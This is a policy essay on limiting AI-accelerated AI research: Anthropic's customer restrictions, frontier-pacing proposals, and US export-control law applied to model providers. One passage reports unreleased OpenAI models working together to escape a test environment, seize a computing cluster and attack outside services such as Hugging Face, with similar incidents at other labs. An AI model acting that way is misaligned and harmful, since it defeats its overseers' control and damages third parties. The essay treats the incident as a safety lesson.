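Anthropic introduced the Fable 5 limits in the same document in which it reported that the model was below its threshold for automated research. These decisions are compatible, because the threshold helps Anthropic decide how much risk its own models pose and what safeguards they need, and less burdensome precautions can reasonably come earlier than more burdensome ones.

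Waiting for proof could also mean acting late. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

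Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where she reads METR's published findings as showing that Anthropic has passed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. By her account of the policy's July version, the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On any of these readings, the public learned of a possible crossing months after it might have happened.

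The provider of a hosted model can add a limit at any time. If Anthropic had waited, others would have had some months of unrestricted use, which Anthropic could have ended whenever the evidence changed. The case for acting early is therefore weaker than it would be for published weights, which nobody can take back.

There is also a problem of consistency, because Anthropic went on using Mythos 5 for its own research. If the speed-up in June was too small to require a halt inside the company, its size alone can't explain why outsiders had to be stopped. The explanation has to come from premise 2, that the same speed-up is more dangerous in some hands than in others. If that is true, a limit below the threshold can be justified, provided that it is narrow and places little burden on the people it affects. It would also help if Anthropic stated in advance what evidence would lead it to tighten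 or end the limit, but its description of the safeguard in the June card includes no such condition.

### Premise 2: some developers' progress is more dangerous

Anthropic's stated concern is that it might speed up developers whose systems pose "similar risks to the ones ours pose", but "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic thus concedes that its own systems are risky and rests its case on a comparison of safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains why the comparison might matter. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

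The best-known failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment. They took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar, less serious incidents. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that dismissing the episode as one company's failure would be a mistake, and that every frontier company should act as though it had happened to them.

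That is a sensible attitude to safety, but it makes premise 2 harder to defend. If all the leading companies have incidents of this kind, the difference between careful and careless companies may be small compared with the danger they share. Anthropic's classifier also doesn't assess a customer's safeguards, so the rival laboratory in California would be blocked even if its safeguards were better than Anthropic's.

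The national-security version of the premise is about who controls the technology. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking a safety agreement with China. Seven of IFP's 23 recommendations aim to extend the US lead. They include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the US government more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated research.

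The safety and national-security versions of the premise have different targets. The safety version would restrict a careless laboratory in California but not a Chinese laboratory with excellent safeguards, while the national-security version would do the reverse. A rule-maker that appeals to both can end up restricting almost anyone, so it should state which version each restriction depends on.

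How much the national-security version of the argument supports depends on the length of the US lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead is much shorter than that, so in his view the safety of the project probably depends on a deal with China, which a policy of staying ahead cannot replace.

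Critics of premise 2 can argue that wider access itself reduces risk, because it allows more safety research and could keep one company from gaining too much power. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and people outside the big companies can study that too if they can use the best models. IFP describes how a company that automates its own research could open up a growing gap between the models it uses internally and those the public can use, which might give it great economic power or an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative, but a rule that stops outsiders from using a model for AI research while its developer does so every day would tend to widen the gap.

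Defenders of restriction can exempt safety researchers, at least in principle, and a developer can publish its own safety findings. The argument about power is harder to answer. Their best reply is probably that each additional developer at the frontier could lose control of a model, and one failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe. This is true, but restriction then reduces the danger of accidents by increasing the danger of concentrated power. Which danger is worse is a matter of judgement, and a company that would hold the power is badly placed to decide.

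Anthropic's redactions show a drawback of applying premise 2 to information as well as to access. The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That may well be correct, but the public then had to take the most important finding about AI research in 2026 largely on trust, as did any legislator deciding whether the research needed restricting.

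### Premises 3 and 4: what denial gains and what it costs

Premise 3 fails wherever the target can get equally good help from another model or under another name.

For premise 4, assume that denying access works and the rival laboratory loses three months. The benefit depends on what others do with that time. Amodei says that an extra year or two from a general slowdown, if spent on alignment research, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. But restricting outsiders does not slow the leading company. If Anthropic is the first to build a dangerous system, the rival's delay will not change when Anthropic builds it.

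The limits cause immediate problems in exchange for this uncertain gain. The university can't get the best help with its study, the student can't reproduce the paper, and the outside evaluator can't measure the restricted ability. An opponent could argue that the limits burden these people for the sake of a delay that makes no difference to the first dangerous system.

The reply is that a lead gives a careful developer time to slow down. A company three months ahead can spend two months testing and still be in front, while a company only a week ahead may feel it can't risk the delay. This seems right, but a lead improves safety only if the leader uses the time for safety work. Premise 4 is therefore partly a prediction about how the restricting company will behave, and it becomes more credible when that company accepts limits on its own research.

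IFP proposes five criteria for government policies on automated AI research, which are also useful for judging limits set by companies. A policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be worth having even if the risk turns out to be low. It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries, or create mechanisms likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. The Fable 5 limits do well on the second criterion because they leave almost all uses unrestricted. They do badly on the fourth, because a cautious competitor gets the same refusal as a reckless one, and on the fifth, because a frontier company decides what its competitors may do with its best model.

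### Slowing everyone, the developer included

Other proposals would limit AI research at every frontier company. Their supporters need to show only that the whole field is moving too fast for its safeguards, not that one developer is more dangerous than another.

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The letter does not specify when to use those tools to slow development. IFP counted over 1,300 signatures. It breaks the letter's case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good response. IFP finds some empirical support for the first claim and mostly qualitative arguments for the other two.

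*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) urges countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The limit would last until research had made the practice safe. The statement, dated 28 September and written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, also calls for investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement including both China and the United States.

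If a frontier model had significantly greater capabilities, Amodei's November proposal would bar its developer from using it to improve future frontier models for a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. This end-use control restricts the same use as the Fable 5 limits, but it applies to the developer. During the wait, the company could still apply the model to medicine or sell it to customers. The rule would be easier to check than one about customers, because a developer knows why its own staff are using a model, and Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.

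Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

Forecasters have estimated how much these waits would delay AI progress. Lifland expects the 60-to-90-day period to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He expects the 14-day version to delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond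 human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other.

Gould and Bostock say the result is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. A blocked customer who falls back on the previous model is in much the same position as a developer during the waiting period. If the waiting period delays research too little to matter, as its critics say, the Fable 5 limits probably wouldn't delay it much more.

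IFP proposes a conditional form of pacing, in which the government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP argues that the government should prepare for this, not that current automation justifies it. IFP also wants to extend the US lead over China, so its report combines this plan for slowing everyone with measures to slow China specifically.

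The table shows what each proposal needs from the four premises.

| Proposal | 1. AI speeds up AI research | 2. Some actors are more dangerous | 3. The limit slows its target | 4. The gain exceeds the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 limits | Needed, for outside customers | Needed | Needed, for customers | Needed; outsiders bear most of the cost |
| Employees' letter | Needed, for companies' own research | Not needed | Not yet; the letter asks for tools that would make it true | Needed only for the cost of preparing |
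| Amodei's waiting period | Needed; a new model must help much more than the last | Not needed | Needed, for all frontier companies the law reaches | Needed; developers bear most of the cost |
| Brakel's immediate limit | Needed, for companies' own research | Not needed | Needed, for companies in every country | Needed now, for an indefinite period |
| IFP's conditional pacing | Needed once a company crosses a threshold | Not needed | Needed after that point | Needed after that point |
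| IFP's measures to extend the US lead | Needed in part; many would matter anyway | Needed, in the national-security version | Needed, for China | Needed |

The proposals that bind everyone replace premise 2 with the simpler claim that faster progress by anyone raises risk. But their version of premise 3 is harder to defend, since a limit on all US companies does not slow a company in China without an agreement or some other form of pressure. This is why Brakel and the employees both ask for international tools, and why Amodei combines his waiting period with export controls.

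Anthropic now supports both kinds of limit, but on very unequal terms. Its own researchers wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while the restriction on customers whose requests count as frontier development has no end date. Anthropic wrote in June that it was worried about "accelerating the overall pace of AI development", and its own research contributes to that pace at least as much as its customers' does. The difference in treatment therefore depends entirely on premise 2, for which Anthropic has published much less evidence than for the claim that its models speed up research.

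## Catch-all export controls: rules that turn on what the exporter knows

Governments have restricted exports by purpose for more than thirty years, mainly through catch-all controls. These require a licence even for an item on no control list if the exporter knows, or the government tells it, that the item is going to a forbidden use or user. Two of the best-documented violations involved computers and chip-design tools, so they give some idea of how a similar rule might work for AI models.

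### Why lists were not enough

A control list describes items by their technical features, so a seller can apply it without knowing anything about the buyer. But weapons programmes also need ordinary goods such as pumps, machine tools and computers. Listing all of these would put much of world trade under licence, but weapons programmes could freely buy any that were left off. In the 1980s Iraq bought a good deal of industrial equipment for its weapons programmes from Western companies.

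A US official's speech, *"Catch All" Controls*, explains that the United States shortened its lists after the Cold War by removing many controls. This helped its companies compete abroad, but the country then needed another way to restrain the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which the speaker calls "our fancy name for 'catch all' controls."

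The White House announced the initiative in December 1990, and the Commerce Department added it to its regulations the following year. The announcement, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater*, also reported that President George H. W. Bush had ruled on several long-delayed applications to export high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China. He approved some of them on condition that strict safeguards kept the machines in civilian use. The European Union included a catch-all in its first common regulation on dual-use exports in 1994, and Japan adopted one in 2002.

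### How Part 744 works

The US catch-alls are in Part 744 of the EAR. BIS tells exporters to read every prohibition in the part and decide whether any applies to the planned transaction. If several apply, the exporter must satisfy them all. According to BIS's training slides, *Part 744 End-Use/End-User Controls*, the prohibitions can cover goods leaving the United States, US-made goods already abroad, foreign goods with enough controlled US content, and some foreign goods made with US technology.

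The table gives four of the main prohibitions.

| Section of the EAR | Forbidden use or user | Items covered | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives, nuclear sites without international safeguards, and certain nuclear fuel plants | Anything subject to the EAR | All except an approved list |
| 744.21 | Military uses and users | Listed items for China and four other countries; anything for Russia and Belarus | Seven countries |
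| 744.22 | Military intelligence | Anything subject to the EAR | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and several others |
| 744.23 | Supercomputers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | From certain chips to anything subject to the EAR, depending on the use | Mainly Macau and countries under a US arms embargo |

All four depend on what the exporter knows when it ships. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* quotes the legal definition of knowledge, which includes certainty or near certainty about a fact and "an awareness of a high probability" of it. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. "Reason to know" is a variant of the same term. An exporter that never got a clear answer about the use may therefore still have known about it in the legal sense. A vague suspicion is not enough, but the definition sets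 no threshold for a high probability.

*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* gives 29 examples of red flags to help exporters spot abnormal circumstances suggesting that an item may be going to a forbidden use, user or country. Some are fairly obvious, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, or a customer who turns down routine installation. The newer ones are mostly about chips and can be very specific. If a bridge or tunnel connects the customer's building to a factory that makes advanced chips, for instance, the exporter has to investigate. The last example concerns customers partly owned by restricted companies, and BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027.

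An exporter generally has no duty to check what the customer says unless there is a red flag. If there is one, the exporter must inquire and then reconsider everything it has learned. It may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, it should either drop the sale or give BIS the information, usually in a licence application. An exporter that goes ahead anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge.

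BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning what a product is for. Such a policy does not protect a company from liability and usually counts against it. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, even if they never told a manager.

The guidance leaves careful exporters with some uncertainty. BIS (2004) proposed a safe harbour (protection from liability) that would have incorporated the red flags, and proposed deleting the sentence "This guidance does not change or interpret the EAR". The guidance still has no safe harbour and still includes that sentence.

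### Services and individual notices

Part 744 also restricts the activities of US persons, who include citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone in the United States. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, as it stood in August 2026, requires them to have a licence to support certain weapons programmes or military-intelligence bodies, even when no item involved is subject to the EAR. Support includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist those programmes or bodies. An American engineer could therefore need a licence to repair a foreign-made pump at a foreign missile plant, even if they export nothing.

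BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024) proposed extending this restriction to support for foreign military users, military production and intelligence services more generally. The August 2026 text still covers only military intelligence, the weapons programmes and some chipmaking activities.

BIS can also settle the question of what an exporter knows by telling it that it needs a licence. It usually does this in an is-informed letter, which names the transactions or customers concerned. According to the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, BIS must see an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to a forbidden use. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give this notice. It can be oral, but a written version must follow within two working days. If the goods are already on their way,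 the exporter must stop the shipment until it has a licence.

These letters are fast, and they let the government act on intelligence that the exporter doesn't have. In August 2022 the government told the chip company Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China, several weeks before BIS published a general rule. It also used a letter to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. But a letter binds only the company that receives it. A competitor can keep selling the same thing until it gets its own letter or learns of a forbidden use, because an exporter with that knowledge needs a licence even without a letter.

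BIS checks licence applications for the same kind of mismatch that the red flags describe. Under the nuclear rule, it considers whether the item suits the stated use, whether that use suits the customer, whether the customer has a history of secret purchasing, and the country's record on nuclear weapons. BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications involving military intelligence.

The European Union gives more of the decision to the authorities. Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821 covers unlisted items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter needs authorisation if its national authority has informed it of such a use. If the exporter is aware of such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation. An exporter that only has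 grounds for suspicion has a duty only if a member state has legislated for one.

A US exporter must decide for itself whether it knows enough to need a licence, and may learn years later that BIS disagrees. An EU exporter that reports what it knows gets a decision before it ships, which helps an honest exporter that is unsure. But the EU's "aware" standard seems narrower than the US "reason to know" standard, so it may put less pressure on exporters that would rather not find out how their products will be used.

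### A sale with two red flags

Suppose a US company makes a vacuum pump that isn't on any control list. A trading company in a country covered by the nuclear rule orders forty pumps and writes that they are for "industrial customers". The description is vague, but many wholesalers would write the same thing. If nothing else looks odd, the exporter can probably ship.

Then the buyer lists a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport for others) as the final destination and declines the installation included in the price. Both are on BIS's list of red flags, so the exporter must now ask who will use the pumps, where, and for what.

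If the buyer names a food-packaging plant, the plant confirms the order, and its own engineers install all its equipment, the exporter has an explanation for both red flags and may ship. The exporter would be wise to keep a record of the answers.

If the buyer only repeats "industrial customers", the exporter should refuse the order or apply for a licence. A signed promise not to use the pumps in a nuclear programme would add little assurance, because it comes from the same buyer who won't name the plant. If the exporter ships the pumps and they end up in a uranium enrichment plant, the exporter can no longer defend itself by saying it didn't know. BIS could argue that the red flags made such a use highly probable and that the exporter avoided finding out.

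The exporter could be liable even if its managers saw nothing wrong. If a technician heard from the buyer that the pumps were for a nuclear institute and told no one, BIS could treat the technician's knowledge as the company's. The exporter's position would be worse if the sales director had told staff not to ask who the pumps were for.

One part of the chip rules, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence to send certain chipmaking items to a factory in China when the exporter knows that the factory makes chips but doesn't know whether it makes advanced ones. Exporters therefore can't avoid the requirement by not asking what the factory makes, but the rule also treats every factory that can't or won't prove what it makes as though it made advanced chips.

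### The computers at Arzamas-16

Arzamas-16 was a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed town of Sarov. The USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reprints the Justice Department's account of how the laboratory obtained American computers. In early 1995 IBM's Russian subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, began negotiating a sale to the laboratory through an agent, Jet InfoSystems. The subsidiary knew the laboratory did research on nuclear explosives.

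At first IBM followed the rules. In February 1996 it applied to the Commerce Department for a licence to sell the laboratory one RS/6000 computer. It also needed a German licence because it planned to ship the computer from Germany. In May the German government told IBM that it would not grant one.

At about the same time, the subsidiary began separate talks with Ofort, a Russian affiliate of the agent, about a network of smaller RS/6000 machines. It arranged for employees of Arzamas-16 to see a similar network in operation at a Japanese government facility. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers with switches and software for about $1.5 million, knowing they would go to Arzamas-16. IBM shipped them from a European facility to a freight forwarder in the Netherlands, and they arrived by truck in early October. Nobody applied for a licence for this sale. Later that month the Commerce Department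 told IBM that it would not grant the original application at that time.

An employee of the subsidiary helped install the 16 machines in November. That month Ofort ordered another computer, worth about $600,000, from the same series as the one in the stalled application. In January 1997, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*, Russia's atomic energy minister said how his country intended to use the computers it had acquired. The computer Ofort had ordered left the Netherlands in February.

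Miller (1998) reported in the Washington Post that the Moscow subsidiary had told IBM headquarters the machines were for oil-field research. On 31 July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts and admitted it had reason to believe that the laboratory would use the computers in work on nuclear explosive devices. The court imposed the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, and the Commerce Department added the maximum civil penalty of $171,000. The department also denied the subsidiary export privileges for two years but suspended the denial for a probation period.

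The penalties came to about four times the value of the sales, but Russia refused to return the computers. It moved the 16 machines to a civilian computing centre under a later agreement between the two governments.

BIS later announced that another supplier, Silicon Graphics, had pleaded guilty to two felony charges for exporting computers to a Russian nuclear laboratory in 1996. The company agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 to settle civil charges, some of which concerned other exports.

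### Cadence and the university that used another name

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells hardware and software for designing computer chips. In February 2015 BIS added one of Cadence's customers, China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive US items. NUDT had built the TianHe supercomputers with US components, and the US government believed the machines supported nuclear weapons work. Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about the listing the same day, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

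Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to sell to NUDT through an account under the name Central South CAD Center, or CSCC. BIS's order lists the signs that CSCC and NUDT were the same customer. CSCC's address, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but 54 Deya Road was on the NUDT campus. The subsidiary wrote training invitations for CSCC staff that named NUDT as their employer. Engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate, and one technician called the site a "military based campus".

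Some employees hid the connection. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to write NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In 2019 an employee had a weekly email recalled and reissued without its reference to the Chinese army.

But senior staff outside the subsidiary also missed or ignored warning signs. In 2016 a vice president responsible for Asia wrote that CSCC made chips for TianHe. In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no forbidden use or user was involved. The finance department had never been able to get CSCC's accounts, and in April 2020 a credit manager found "literally nothing about them in English" on the internet. Managers treated this as a credit risk, and the subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC.

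Cadence's US lawyers found the connection in about September 2020, after a change to the military end-use rule led them to check customers more carefully. Cadence stopped selling to CSCC and then transferred CSCC's software and chip designs to Phytium, a company that shared staff with CSCC and that one employee described as "the same customer". Three other companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, were also able to download Cadence's software after Cadence cut them off, though mostly without the keys needed to run it.

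In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. It admitted 56 unlicensed sales and loans to CSCC, worth $45.3 million. The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and the civil penalty was $95.3 million, but each agency credited payments made to the other. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) puts the net total at more than $140.6 million, about three times the value of those exports.

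According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence's $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks*, one export control officer was responsible for Cadence's entire compliance programme, while some sales staff earned commissions, so it is not very surprising that the information did not reach anyone who would act on it.

### How much the record proves

The Cadence case supports a broad reading of the knowledge standard. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* calls it the first significant corporate settlement based expressly on the full definition of knowledge, after a $5.8 million settlement in August 2024. The law firm concludes that a customer's assurances do not overcome red flags unless the exporter also investigates.

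However, neither case was a hard test of the standard. IBM's licence application showed that it knew who the customer was, and Cadence's staff had visited the campus. More importantly, the government never had to prove what anyone calculated on a particular computer. Arzamas-16 existed to work on nuclear weapons, so the likely use was clear from the buyer's identity. Cadence broke an end-user rule, which applied even though many of the items would not normally have needed a licence for China, and the question was whether it knew who CSCC was. These cases are good evidence that governments can punish a seller for ignoring a customer's identity, but weaker evidence that they can punish one for misjudging a legitimate customer's purpose.

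They are also evidence of delay, since Cadence's sales continued for more than five years after the listing. Still, Cadence's lawyers did find the problem because the rules had changed. The catch-all may also have stopped cautious companies from making other sales, which enforcement figures would not count.

The same is true of sales that companies refuse unnecessarily. An exporter that turns away an innocent buyer loses the profit on one order, but if it sells to a guilty one, it may pay several times the value of the order and face criminal charges. For a small order, refusing is often cheaper than investigating. An honest buyer in a country with a bad reputation can therefore lose access to goods it could legally buy, and it usually cannot appeal because no government made the decision.

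### The catch-all reaches AI

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) put advanced AI chips on the control list and expanded the controls on items for supercomputers and chipmaking. Under the supercomputer provision, an exporter needs a licence for certain chips and computers if it knows they will go into a supercomputer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or help to develop, run or repair one. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion calculations a second at high numerical precision, or 200 quadrillion at a lower one, in a space of no more than 41,600 cubic feet.

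The supercomputer rule changed what the exporter has to know. The nuclear rule depends on whether someone will use a computer for nuclear work, while the supercomputer rule applies to any very powerful computer in a country it covers, whether the computer simulates warheads or the weather. Exporters can establish a computer's power and location much more easily than its use, but the supercomputer rule also stops many more legitimate projects.

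The supercomputer rule had no expiry date, and BIS has amended the section several times. In November 2026 BIS added the separate end-use control on remote access to chips in data centres.

BIS also tried to apply the older weapons catch-alls directly to AI training. In its policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS named three activities that may need a licence if the company or person has knowledge that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

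- supplying advanced chips to a cloud company that will use them to train models for customers headquartered in China or another targeted country
- changing the use or user of chips that a cloud company already has, so that they will train such models
- providing a service, as a US person, that may assist the training

BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for supporting this kind of training even if they hadn't broken any rules.

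The statement created no new regulation, but it may have made it harder for exporters to claim ignorance. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) argues that it "confer[s] 'knowledge' on the exporter community" and can therefore trigger licence requirements for items that would not otherwise need a licence. This seems partly right. After BIS publicly linked AI training for Chinese companies to military intelligence, an exporter could hardly claim to be unaware of the possibility. But BIS wrote only that access to the chips "has the potential to enable" these uses, which does not mean that they are highly probable. The statement probably does more to create a duty to ask questions than to prove knowledge in any particular sale.

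The provisions on weapons and on support by US persons were still in force in August 2026, so the statement still has a legal basis. It matters less for large data centres under the November 2026 rule, which requires a licence above the computing threshold even if the model has no military purpose. The statement still matters below that threshold and for services.

One of the 29 red flags concerned AI models themselves. Cloud companies that helped certain foreign customers train a controlled model were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. This red flag depended on the list entry for model weights, which BIS has since removed.

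### What a model provider has reason to know

None of these rules forbids helping the rival laboratory in California with its pretraining pipeline, because AI research is not a forbidden end use in Part 744 and a sale from one Californian company to another is not normally an export. But if the Singapore reseller's client were a Chinese military-intelligence agency, a US provider that knew this and helped with the pipeline could be performing a service that assists the agency. The restriction on US persons might then apply even if an answer from a hosted model does not count as an export of the model.

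A government could extend the catch-all to AI research by adding frontier model development to the forbidden uses. It would need a workable definition, perhaps based on computing power, as it did for supercomputers. The rule's reach would then depend on what a provider had reason to know about a customer's intended use.

The pump maker sees an order and a few emails, and may hear nothing about the pumps after delivery. A model provider can see every request, the attached files and the code that the model writes, often over several months. Many of BIS's red flags have close equivalents in a provider's records. A customer may call itself a university but upload settings for a cluster of 20,000 chips, like the bakery that orders lasers. A reseller may be unwilling to name its client. A new customer may continue a banned customer's project, using the same code.

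The use also happens partly on the provider's servers. When the laboratory asks for a pipeline, providing it is already help with AI research, so the provider can observe the restricted activity directly. It can't observe what happens to the trained model later. The knowledge standard would therefore suit a ban on helping with large training runs much better than a ban on helping with models for military intelligence, where the provider would have to predict what somebody else will do.

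Whether a provider knows what its computers have recorded is less clear. In the Cadence case, people had seen the evidence, and the law could attribute their knowledge to the company. If a classifier flags a customer's requests four hundred times and no employee looks at the results, a court would have to decide whether the company was aware of anything. BIS's warning about self-blinding suggests that the company would be in a weak position, since BIS expects firms to bring such information to responsible senior officials. Its position would be worse if it had deleted its logs to avoid learning about customers. Protecting privacy is a much better reason to delete them, though the provider would still know just as little.

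Providers might respond by refusing too much. An exporter of pumps can rely on what its customer says as long as nothing suspicious comes to its attention. A provider that scans millions of conversations will find something suspicious about many honest customers, including the student who uses code written for eight thousand chips on a cluster of eight. If each of these findings created a duty to investigate, with penalties on the scale of Cadence's, the provider would have a strong reason to block the student without asking questions.

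## Deemed exports: sharing technology with foreign nationals at home

Under a catch-all control, an exporter must consider what its customer intends. The deemed-export rule, another part of the EAR, mostly doesn't depend on intent. If a US company reveals technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, even if they never plan to return. The reasoning is that people can take what they learn home.

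The deemed export rule once depended on purpose. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General explains in *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) that before 1994 the rule covered releases made "with the knowledge or intent" that the data would go abroad. Companies asked for clearer language, and BIS's predecessor replaced that test with one based on nationality. The inspector general asked about the change, but BIS had very little information on it.

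### What counts as a release

BIS's *Part 734*, as it stood in August 2026, defines a deemed export as releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Technology here means information, such as an engineering design, a manual or training in a technique. Letting a foreign employee handle a machine is therefore not a deemed export unless the employee learns controlled information from it.

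The rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. This is presumably because source code reveals how the program works. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, though this is difficult and inefficient.

A release can occur when a foreign person learns technology or source code by inspecting an item, or when someone passes the information on in speech or writing. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release until the information is revealed. Lawyers disagree about whether answering a prompt on a hosted model could count as a release.

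The relevant country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A person born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the separate rules for military technology, are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, ITAR counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship, as well as any country of permanent residence.

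The rule does not apply to US citizens (including naturalised ones), permanent residents (green-card holders) or people with protected status, such as refugees. For everyone else, the employer or host needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the person's country. An employer may therefore need a licence to show a document to a Chinese engineer but not to show it to a British colleague.

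### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions keep most university science outside the regulations. The first, for publicly available material, covers library books, talks at open conferences, posts on public websites and manuscripts that researchers submit to journals for publication.

The second is for technology and software that arise from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. A sponsor may still check a paper to make sure it doesn't reveal the sponsor's confidential information.

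The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything that goes into it. If a company lends a university a confidential design for an experiment, the design remains subject to the regulations even if the findings aren't. A finding can become subject to the regulations later if the researchers decide to keep it secret.

The rule therefore still depends on purpose, because the exclusion turns on whether researchers intend to publish. The inspector general objected that anyone could claim this intention and later change their mind. The line between teaching and industry can also look arbitrary. A university may teach foreign students to design high-performance machine tools in a course listed in its catalogue, but a company needs a licence to teach them the same material in a proprietary course.

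### An engineer, a machine and a recipe

Suppose an engineer with Chinese citizenship and a US work visa joins a Californian laboratory that coats jet engine parts. The laboratory has a coating machine and the maker's confidential manual. It also has its own secret recipe, which lists the temperatures, gas mixtures and timings for each coating. Assume sending the recipe to China would require a licence.

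On the first day, the engineer walks past the finished machine. This is not a release, because the outside of the machine doesn't reveal how to build it or how the laboratory makes its coatings. It could become a release if a technician opened the machine and explained its design.

The engineer then reads the manual. If the maker had put it on a public website, the regulations would not apply. Because the manual is confidential, reading it is a release, but the laboratory may not need a licence. Many controls cover technology for the "use" of a machine, which BIS defines as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006) confirmed that all six must be present, because technology covering all of them could give someone enough knowledge to copy or improve the machine. A manual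 that explains only how to operate the machine would not meet that test. However, some entries on the control list name individual activities, and for those one activity can be enough.

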